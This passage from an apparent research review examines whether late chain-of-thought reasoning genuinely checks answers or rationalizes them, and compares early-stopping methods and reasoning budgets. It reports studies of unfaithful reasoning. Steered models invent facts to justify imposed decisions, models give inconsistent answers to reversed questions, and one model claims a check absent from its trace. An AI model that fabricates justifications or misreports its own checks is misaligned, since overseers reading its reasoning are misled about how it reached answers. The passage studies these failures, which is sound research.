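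A prompt asking for critical thinking barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no special prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. Having two copies of the model debate the question may have helped with forecasts, where 12 of 18 scores were negative, though none differed significantly from zero. On conference decisions, every debate score was positive.

Random errors by the judge probably don't explain the positive scores, because if the judge scores an early belief too high by chance, the next change will look like a fall, which pushes M down. Hedging is a more serious alternative. Models often open by listing considerations and close with a definite conclusion. A judge would score the opening near 0.5 and the conclusion nearer 0 or 1, so M would be positive even if the conclusion followed from the evidence. The score can also miss a violation, since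 a model that raises every belief by 0.05 has a slope of zero.

Settings with higher scores made worse forecasts, which harmless hedging wouldn't explain. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence that entrenchment causes errors, but a correlation across models and prompts can't establish that, and they didn't find the same relationship for conference decisions. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of the first and last beliefs in the same traces.

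### Change the decision and see what the reasoning does

Researchers can also impose a decision on a model by steering it, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations as it writes. Reasoning that checks the decision should sometimes lead the model back to its original answer, whereas rationalization should support whatever decision the researchers impose.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso steered five small models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded activations just before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference. This difference predicted the final answer well on most tasks. It was least predictive on logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy most. Adding the difference to the activations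 pushed the model towards "yes", and subtracting it pushed the model towards "no".

Steering often flipped answers that had been right, in over half of cases by Jo's summary. But a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would also flip about half the time, and steering in random directions levelled off near that rate. The better evidence is that steering in the answer direction flipped more answers than steering in random directions of the same size.

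Some of the steered traces look like rationalization. In one, the model called the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player, which supported the answer the steering favoured. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

The most common kind of flipped trace had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow from what the model had written. Cox and colleagues had a language model label the flipped traces, then took a random sample of 200 to see how consistent the labels were. In that sample, 108 traces were of this kind, 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises that didn't support it. The 108 look like a general breakdown in reasoning, which became more common as the steering got stronger.

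Even the invented premises may have come from corrupted recall, if steering made the model retrieve the wrong sport for Messi and it then reasoned properly from that mistake. The cases where the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning count against this as a full explanation, because the answer changed without any support from the text. But steering stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so it may have biased the answer directly.

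The same paper also contains evidence that a model can have an answer early and still give it up. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of answers. The reasoning on that task was mostly post-hoc, but contrary findings could still change the conclusion, and rationalization requires that they can't. However, the models might never have written the contrary reasoning themselves.

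None of those five models was trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, steering had a negligible effect compared with steering in random directions. They suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the text itself.

#### Reasoning models choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering reasoning models. They studied the choice between calling a software tool and replying without one. A probe could predict this choice with high accuracy before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. They then steered the model towards or away from a tool call on 100 examples at a time. They report that steering flipped the choice in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest steering.

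| Model and benchmark | Flipped to a tool call | Flipped away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

Two language models then compared each steered trace with the original. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The model replied without steering that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

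This was typical of flips towards a tool call. Across both models and benchmarks, the judges agreed on a label for 161 such flips. In 108 of these the model invented facts, settings or wishes of the user, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it, for a combined 97%. Only four of the 88 labelled flips away from a tool call fell into either category. In the others, the model mostly hedged at length, wavered, or argued fluently for not using the tool.

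The task partly explains this difference and the 97%. A model has to invent a missing detail or overlook a mismatch to call an unsuitable tool, but it needs only a doubt to avoid calling one.

Flips in the other direction may be harder to spot, because a reader who sees only the steered trace might mistake it for caution. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, a steered model questioned whether the city's name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much as it had before steering, and asked the user for more information.

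Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model throughout the trace. A cleaner test would steer it only until it had formed a decision, then stop and see whether its reasoning returned to the original choice. A follow-up could also use decisions caused by something in the prompt. Jo cites work along these lines by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who detected hint-induced motivated reasoning from the model's activations before it began to write. Their method did at least as well as monitors that read the whole trace.

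### Ask the question both ways round

Paired questions can reveal rationalization without changing the model's activations. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" in separate conversations. If a model answers "no" to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument must be wrong.

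One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the trace that the paper shows, it noted that India is in the northern hemisphere. By the same argument, the answer to the second question is "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

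Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across the whole group of questions the pair came from, and the errors went in that direction. These rules exclude most inconsistencies that arise by chance.

| Model | Share of pairs flagged |
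|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The reasoning models have the lowest rates. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the differences between their rates may be more informative than the rates themselves.

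The main objection is that wording affects which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and a different date when it comes second, it can give inconsistent answers without defending a conclusion. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so faulty recall could explain about half of them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the errors tend to favour the answer the model is already biased towards, and that probes could partly detect this bias before the reasoning began. Faulty recall also can't explain another 18% of pairs, in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as in the river example.

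Ambiguous questions may also inflate the rates. Earlier versions of the work reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, which stricter filtering lowered to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the final dataset is still ambiguous. That is more than the share flagged for the best models, so ambiguous questions could account for most of what was flagged for them.

However, the test only detects rationalization that depends on the question's wording. A model that always argues that X is larger than Y would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so it would pass however one-sided its arguments were. A low rate rules out a strong habit of defending "yes" or "no", but the model may still be defending a fixed belief about the world.

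The same paper also found cases where a model claimed to have done a check that did not appear in its trace. On a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then said that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all the remaining cases. The conclusion was right, but the trace contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the model judged the same step invalid. For all three developers tested, shortcuts like this were less common in reasoning models.

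### Reasoning that misses the deciding fact

Some late reasoning never reaches the fact that would decide the question, so it is neither a real check nor clearly a rationalization. For example, Jo asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The deciding fact is that the car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive.

Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. It did no better when the prompt mentioned that the car was parked in the user's driveway. In one trace that Jo describes, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort. It came close to the deciding fact once, writing "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", but then moved on and recommended walking.

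Jo describes this kind of reasoning as advocacy for an answer fixed in advance. A simpler explanation is that the model took the question to be about a short trip and never corrected that reading. Defining rationalization by how the model would treat contrary findings can't settle which explanation is right, because the model never makes such a finding. An experimenter could tell them apart by inserting "The car has to be at the car wash" partway through the trace. If the model switched to driving, it had overlooked the fact. If it found a new reason to walk, that would be much stronger evidence of rationalization.

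### Whether longer reasoning makes it worse

A longer trace gives a model more chances to find a mistake or to justify it. Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.009) between the length of the reasoning and inconsistent answers to paired questions. But when they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the share of flagged pairs rose slightly.

The reason is that, with more tokens, the model sometimes gave an unjustified answer where it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. It declined at least once in ten attempts on 27.1% of questions with the small budget, but on only 6.5% with the large one. In about 80% of the pairs flagged at the large budget, the model had declined at least once at the small one. When the researchers inspected the longer reasoning, they found that it sometimes ended in invented grounds for "yes" or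 "no".

Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. At the strongest setting on When2Call, Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped 62% of decisions towards a tool call with reasoning on and 29% with it off. The difference may be due more to the steering method than to reasoning, because the researchers added the steering vector at every token and so applied it more times in longer outputs.

The Martingale Scores are little evidence that reinforcement learning makes entrenchment worse. With no special prompt, DeepSeek R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, had lower scores than DeepSeek V3 in all three subjects, for example 0.050 against 0.116 on opinions. But the score measures drift in a single step. If R1 takes more steps, its total drift could be as large or larger. He and colleagues say they haven't studied models like R1 systematically.

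#### Longer reasoning can lose a right answer

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse. In one of its tasks, the user has an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits that makes, so the correct answer is always two. Between the description and the question, the prompt includes up to five irrelevant sentences containing numbers, such as statements about probability.

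The experiment varied reasoning length in two ways. The controlled version asked for more or less reasoning, and the natural version ranked five responses to each question by length. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% in both versions as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural version.

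Ranking responses to the same question by length keeps the difficulty constant, but a response may be long because the model got confused. R1's accuracy didn't fall in the same way when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, which points to this explanation. For Claude Opus 4, either the length itself or the instruction to think longer does seem to have lowered its accuracy.

The harm doesn't look like rationalization, though. In the traces that Gema and colleagues examined, the reasoning turned to the irrelevant numbers, then to the simple answer, and then back to the numbers. The models abandoned an easy correct answer, which is nearly the opposite of defending a fixed one, so an overseer who checks only for rationalization would miss this failure.

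The tasks were also designed to make accuracy fall as reasoning got longer. The same study found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget on a version of the counting task that included irrelevant computer code. When the models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

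Training can also change the effect of reasoning length. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model collapse and brought no clear benefit to one trained with standard reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning of only about 35–40 tokens. Such short traces are weak evidence about what happens after 10,000 tokens, but they show that longer reasoning doesn't inevitably cause harm.

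#### Stopping when the answer looks right

A model could also bias the result by choosing when to stop. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, describes people who end a search as soon as it favours the conclusion they want, and who ask for more evidence when it doesn't. His example of the second habit is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had yet shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms.

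This pattern alone doesn't show that a model is biased. The two-check plan also stops after a favourable check and continues after an adverse one, because another check could change the answer only if the first was adverse. The final probability of A still averages 0.9, so the plan passes the expected-evidence test.

A fairer test would compare points where the model is equally confident in its current answer but started with different answers. Suppose it now gives A a probability of 0.69 and has the same checks still available. It should be equally likely to keep reasoning whether A was its first answer or one it has just switched to. If it reliably stops sooner when A was its first answer, it is favoring that answer because it came first.

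### Late corrections and harmless justification

The clearest evidence that late reasoning can be real checking comes from traces where it overturns an answer, and Jo's experiment contains a few. The model recommended driving to the car wash in nine of the 105 runs with reasoning on and one of the 105 with it off. Jo examined six of these ten runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle classified five of the six as leaning towards "walk" just before the model committed to an answer. On unrelated text it answered "drive" 83% of the time, so a bias towards "walk" doesn't explain these readings.

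Six traces are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, where both the text and the probe moved to a new answer at step 38. They also fit the finding that models backtrack more often when their internal answer is unstable. Late reasoning evidently can change a model's answer, though it seldom did on the car-wash question.

Justifying an existing answer may also often be sensible. Cox and colleagues argue that a model with limited compute shouldn't re-derive an answer it already has, and that it may do better to keep a confident first answer than to accept a later step that contradicts it. Suppose a first answer is right 95% of the time and a check is right 80% of the time. If the check contradicts the first answer, there is still an 83% chance that the first answer was right. A model that keeps its answer in this case is weighing the evidence correctly,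 even if its trace looks like rationalization.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) explains how much evidence such a trace gives a reader. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills in supporting signs above it. Those signs can't make the conclusion more likely to be true, because the arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then works out a probability from them, so the conclusion depends on the signs.

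The reply *Against the Bottom Line* points out that some process had to choose the conclusion. If that process was reliable, so is the conclusion, whatever arguments someone later writes for it. Yudkowsky's essay makes largely the same point, since it traces the quality of a decision to the process that actually produced it.

In the two-check example, a model that merely justifies its first answer is right 90% of the time, however persuasive its trace. If the model really checks, the answers that survive are right 96% of the time. Justification therefore doesn't make the answers less accurate, but a reader who mistakes it for checking will expect 4% of them to be wrong when 10% are.

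Justification does more harm when the first answer is wrong, because it gives the reader reasons to accept the mistake. An argument the reader can verify, such as the earlier proof that 91 is not prime, is an exception.

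## Choose a rule for stopping on a single question

A stopping rule can use only the reasoning written so far. The simplest rule stops after a set number of tokens. Other rules use trial answers that the model gives along the way, or a predictor trained on finished traces. This extra information lets a rule stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones, but getting it takes extra tokens or training, and it can be misleading on unfamiliar kinds of question.

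### Cap the number of tokens

A fixed cap cuts every trace off at the same number of tokens. You can choose that number by running the model at several caps on sample questions and comparing the accuracy each increase adds with the extra tokens it uses. The table does this with results from *Settle*, which tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The last column divides the extra tokens by the extra accuracy, which gives the extra tokens used per additional correct answer. A higher cap is worthwhile only if one more correct answer justifies that many tokens.

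| Increase in the cap | Extra tokens used per question | Extra accuracy (points) | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 to 3,072 | 674 | 5.8 | 11,600 |
| 3,072 to 4,096 | 491 | 3.9 | 12,700 |
| 4,096 to 6,144 | 666 | 3.9 | 17,000 |
| 6,144 to 8,192 | 417 | 1.9 | 22,500 |
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 671 | 2.3 | 29,700 |

Doubling the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens adds only 671 tokens per question because most traces finish well before either limit. At $10 per million tokens, this last increase costs about 30 cents per extra right answer. If a right answer is worth more than that, the highest of these caps is the best one.

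A token cap shortens the wrong traces. With a cap of 4,096, a trace whose answer settles at 800 tokens and that ends at 3,500 keeps all its late reasoning, while a trace that needs 5,000 tokens to find the answer is cut off before reaching it.

### Stop when a trial answer is confident

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced DEER, which works as follows.

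1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often begins a new line of thought.
2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model gives a trial answer.
3. The software takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in the trial answer, and averages these probabilities.
4. If the average is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the reasoning ends and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model carries on from where it was.

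Across four models and four benchmarks, DEER shortened output by 31–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7–5.7 points. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report that it shortened output by 19.1–80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0% across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

The gain in accuracy comes partly from stopping the model before it abandons a right answer and partly from making it answer before it runs out of tokens. In *Settle*'s tests, Qwen3-4B's full reasoning scored 93.89% when unfinished responses counted as wrong, and 95.23% when the software made the model answer at the token limit. DEER scored 94.81% either way, so it did better than full reasoning under the first scoring method and worse under the second.

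The net gain also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, Yang and colleagues' figures imply that DEER turned 31 wrong answers into right ones and 24 right answers into wrong ones. Those 24 include questions where the model would have corrected its answer if DEER hadn't stopped it early.

#### Confidence that carries little information

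*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. DEER therefore also requires these models to end their reasoning on their own after giving the trial answer. On MATH-500, relying on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the variants tested, and using only the extra requirement gave higher accuracy.

*Settle*'s runs support the same conclusion. Lowering DEER's threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 left accuracy almost unchanged (94.83% and 94.93%) and saved only 218 tokens per question, so the threshold probably accounts for little of DEER's performance.

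Averaging causes another problem when answers are long. Suppose a trial answer is a 100-token program in which 95 tokens are routine, with probabilities near 1, and five important tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. The average is about 0.975, so the answer passes the threshold, although the model gives that exact program a probability of only about 3%. Yang and colleagues recognise this dilution and suggest applying the threshold only to the key tokens.

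#### What the checks cost

Trial answers add little computation when they are short. On MATH-500, they added 114 to 229 tokens per question, depending on the settings. In code generation, a complete answer averages about 600 tokens, so frequent trial answers can use up much of the token savings from early exit.

Token counts are also an unreliable guide to running time. *Settle* reports that on 100 problems run one at a time, DEER took 1,341 seconds and full reasoning took 2,000. In batches of 32, DEER took 521 seconds and full reasoning took only 324, even though DEER wrote fewer tokens. For a system that serves many users at once, it is better to measure the time directly.

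### Stop when the answer is stable

Another option is to stop once the model has given the same trial answer several times in a row. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, forced an answer at sentence boundaries and stopped after a fixed number of consecutive identical answers.

The rule worked well on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning. QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 43.0% with 45% fewer tokens. On harder tasks, accuracy fell sharply, from 98% to 59% on MATH-500 and from 76.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 AIME. The model can repeat a wrong guess for several sentences before it has done the reasoning that would correct it. Requiring more matches would avoid some of these early exits but would mean more checks and longer traces.

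#### How Settle learns from finished traces

*Settle* avoids this guesswork in training because its labels come from finished traces. The model then learns to recognise stopping points while it is still reasoning.

1. The model makes 20 attempts at each of 50 mathematics problems, which gives 1,000 traces.
2. The software forces a short answer at up to 40 points in each trace and once more at the end.
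3. It labels every point from the settling point onwards "stop" and every earlier point "continue".
4. Training raises the probability of the end-of-reasoning token at the "stop" points and lowers it at the "continue" points.
5. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

If p is the probability of the end-of-reasoning token at a labelled point, and y is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", the training loss there is

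−[w · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

The weight w controls how strongly training discourages the model from continuing after its answer has settled. The main experiments set w to 0.10, so a missed chance to stop counts for much less than a premature stop. Without the penalty in the last step, the model repeated the end token or gave no final answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03%.

After training, the model ends its own reasoning during ordinary generation, so the software no longer needs trial answers. One training run took about 56 minutes on one H100 data-centre chip, and collecting the forced answers took about another half hour.

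#### Why a correct answer is not yet a stopping point

In one trace about a pie chart, the forced answer first reached the correct value, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed to 106 and returned to 107, where it stayed from 1,573 tokens onwards. Settle labels the point at 1,235 tokens "continue".

Stopping at 1,235 tokens would have given the right answer and saved 338 tokens, but the model can't check whether 107 is correct while it is reasoning. It has to learn what reasoning looks like when the answer is settled, and reasoning in which the answer is about to change is a poor example of that.

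*Settle* tests this by training one version on points where the answer was correct and stayed correct, and another on all points where the answer was correct, whether or not it stayed correct. The first version scored 94.03% and the second 93.12%, but the first used about 4% more tokens. The first version's advantage was not consistent when the cap was 8,192 tokens instead of 16,384.

The trained model did learn something about which answers last. We can see this in pairs of prefixes that have the same length and both give the right answer, but where only one keeps that answer as reasoning continues. In about 70% of these pairs, the trained model gave a higher probability of stopping at the prefix whose answer lasted. The original model did no better than chance.

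Of the 20,778 "stop" labels, 689 were at points where the answer was wrong and stayed the same for the rest of the recorded trace. Stopping there loses nothing if the model would never have corrected itself. But 45.9% of the training traces were cut off at 8,192 tokens, so some of those answers might have changed later. The labels could teach a model to stop on hard problems just before it would have corrected its answer.

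### Work out the price of the remaining tokens

The table compares these rules for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, making the model answer whenever it reached the token limit. Token counts include DEER's checks.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens | 95.23% | 4,829 |
| DEER, default settings | 94.81% | 3,653 |
| DEER, more trial answers allowed | 94.81% | 3,153 |
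| Cap of 4,096 tokens | 87.70% | 3,115 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.73% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.71% | 2,356 |

Settle is 7 points more accurate than the 4,096-token cap and uses fewer tokens. It uses only about 250 fewer tokens than DEER, with nearly the same accuracy, but is considerably faster in batches.

Compared with Settle at w = 0.10, full reasoning used 1,925 more tokens per question and was 0.5 points more accurate. The extra reasoning therefore cost

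1,925 / 0.005 = 385,000 tokens per extra right answer

At $10 per million tokens, that is $3.85, so full reasoning pays only if a right answer is worth at least that much more than a wrong one.

The same calculation can also compare the two Settle models. Moving from w = 0.25 to w = 0.10 adds 548 tokens and 1.02 points, or about 54,000 tokens (54 cents) per extra right answer. Of these three options, w = 0.25 is best when the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is below 54 cents, w = 0.10 is best when it is between 54 cents and $3.85, and full reasoning is best above that.

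The $3.85 figure is very uncertain because the 95% interval for Settle's effect on accuracy runs from a loss of 1.27 points to a gain of 0.27. If the true loss is 1.27 points, full reasoning is worth its cost once a right answer is worth about 152,000 tokens, or $1.52. If Settle doesn't reduce accuracy at all, full reasoning is never worth its extra cost. The interval reflects only the choice of problems, not the variation between training runs.

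The price of an extra right answer also depends on the task. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, Settle saved 3,209 tokens per question but lost 3.7 points of accuracy, so full reasoning used only about 87,000 more tokens for each extra right answer. On OlympiadBench, Settle was 3.8 points more accurate than full reasoning and used 36% fewer tokens. A user who applied the MATH-500 price to Minerva would stop too early whenever a right answer was worth between 87 cents and $3.85.

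### Forecast what more reasoning would achieve

Confidence and stability describe the current answer, but the decision to stop also depends on what further reasoning would do to it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that stopping improves accuracy exactly when the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one. Even a perfect forecast of the final answer's accuracy isn't enough without an estimate of the current answer's accuracy.

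Suppose finishing the trace would take another 5,000 tokens, and each token costs 0.00001 of a right answer. The remaining reasoning then costs 0.05.

| Chance of being right now | Chance of being right at the end | Value of finishing, after cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Continue |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | Stop |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Continue |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Stop |

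A rule based only on current confidence can't distinguish between the first two cases, or between the last two. In the second case, the model is probably wrong but should stop, because more reasoning is unlikely to improve its answer.

#### BELT's four forecasts

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, developed BELT, which trains a probe to make four forecasts from the model's activations:

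- **Now:** the answer would be right if the model stopped here.
- **End:** the answer will be right if the model finishes by itself.
- **Later:** the model will have a right answer at some later point, even if it then loses it.
- **Same:** the current answer matches the one the model will finish with, whether or not it is right.

"Later" matters because you can continue now and still stop before the trace ends. If the model is likely to find the right answer and then abandon it, the best plan is to continue and stop before it does. "Same" identifies cases where continuing would probably leave the answer unchanged, even if nobody knows whether that answer is correct.

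The probe learns from forced answers in finished traces, and a linear rule turns its forecasts into a decision to stop or continue. Ni and colleagues fit this rule to maximise accuracy minus a penalty for each token used. The forecasts don't depend on the penalty, so when it changes, one can refit the rule or move its threshold without retraining the probe. Training a separate controller for each penalty, as *OS-Pruner* does, took about 55 times as much computing time for five penalty values on one of the models.

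The fitted rule that uses the four forecasts directly behaves much as the theory of stopping suggests. When the penalty per token is low, the rule seldom stops, and its decision depends mainly on how much the model has already written. It stops where "End" is low relative to "Now" when the penalty is high.

BELT cut token use by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think on five mathematics benchmarks outside its training data, with no loss of average accuracy. At half the usual tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.1% with BELT, 55.4% with a fixed cap and 42.2% with DEER, compared with 66.7% for full reasoning. DEER did far better with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, so its results with one model don't reliably predict its results with another.

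Ni and colleagues got the 41% and 51% savings from accuracy curves for the test questions, which a real user wouldn't have in advance. When they chose the settings on separate questions, BELT still saved 41–44% with Qwen3-1.7B and lost no more than one point of accuracy. The two less obvious forecasts seem to add little. Removing "Same" from the rule's inputs lowered the combined score for accuracy and compute by at most 0.007.

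#### Training on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, had already tried to teach a model to weigh the benefit of reasoning against its cost. Their method gives each reasoning trace a reward based on how much it raises the probability of the known right answer:

reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ · log(length)

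The constant γ sets the weight on length. For each training question, the model writes four traces. The method keeps the correct trace with the highest reward and trains the model on it, then repeats the process with the improved model.

Across three models, this cut generated tokens by 20–37% compared with ordinary prompting and an earlier training method, with similar or better accuracy. The models also learned to write less on easier questions. Mistral-7B averaged 32 tokens on questions that another small model could answer without reasoning, and 125 on hard ones.

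The reward differs from the value of computation in two ways that matter for long traces. It uses the logarithm of probability, so raising the chance of being right from 1% to 2% adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 100%. It also uses the logarithm of length, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens is penalized no more than going from 100 to 200, although a provider would charge ten times as much for the added tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to length, but found the logarithmic one more stable. Their traces averaged fewer than 200 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about late reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

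As another side effect, the method trains the model on some post-hoc reasoning. When none of the four traces reaches the right answer, the method gives the model that answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there.

#### A separate model as controller

A more recent approach, *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives the decision to a second model. This 4-billion-parameter controller reads the trace at paragraph breaks and chooses whether the reasoner should continue, be more concise, skip ahead or stop. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for the shorter correct ones. It needs only the reasoner's text, not its activations or probabilities.

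MetaCtrl shortened a 7-billion-parameter reasoner's output by 53.3% and raised its average accuracy by 4.7 points. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoner that it hadn't been trained with, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 62.1%, compared with 62.3% for full reasoning. MetaCtrl's training reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, so a buyer should add the cost of running the controller, especially when the reasoner is small.

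### Test the rule on the questions it will face

Most stopping rules come from work on mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on five models, using tasks in mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge, and found that no method was consistently best.

The factual questions were especially difficult. Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% on them with DEER, which was worse than its 52.4% with no reasoning and 56.9% with full reasoning. On programming tasks, the first 20 tokens of a trial answer were often standard opening lines, which are almost no help in predicting whether the program will work.

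Training doesn't remove the problem. TERMINATOR, a controller that Nguyen and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, scored 45.0% with gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics and science tasks, compared with 82.4% for full reasoning and 38.1% for no reasoning. BELT's probe, also trained on mathematics, transferred better. With OLMo-3-7B-Think, it saved 30–44% of tokens on programming tasks and lowered accuracy by no more than one point. Ni and colleagues found that BELT could remove 85% of the tokens in one text-based game without lowering the score. In another game, where reasoning raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version saved 20% without loss, but the margin of error was almost as large as the saving.

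For most of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, stopping too early caused more failures than continuing past a right answer. Models did lose right answers, though. When the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random points, accuracy fell between earlier and later points slightly more than chance would explain, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare each method with an ideal rule that always picks the smallest budget giving a right answer. With one model, this rule scored 73.0% on the factual questions, compared with 54.0% for full reasoning. The gap suggests room for improvement, but part of it is luck that no real rule could exploit. Many of the questions have only two options, so someone who guesses several times and gets credit for any correct guess will also score well.

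Before using a stopping rule, one should compare it with a plain cap that uses the same average number of tokens, on questions like those it will be used on. The comparison should include the compute used by the rule's checks and count separately how many right answers the rule loses and how many wrong ones it corrects. Some methods set their threshold to keep a chosen risk below a limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists Conformal Thinking as one of these, while DEER's 0.95 threshold has no such guarantee. The guarantee depends on new questions resembling those used to set the threshold, so the rule should be tested again when the task changes.

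## Set a reasoning budget across questions and deadlines

A stopping rule applies to one trace at a time, but people running a model usually have to choose settings for thousands of questions before seeing any of them. The best guide is a performance profile, which plots accuracy against computation for a sample of similar questions.

### Work out what each increase in the limit buys

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured such a profile for Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They let each trace run to its natural end, then cut it at several limits and forced an answer. A trace that had ended before the limit kept its own answer. The model scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Doubling the limit to 16,384 resulted in one fewer correct answer.

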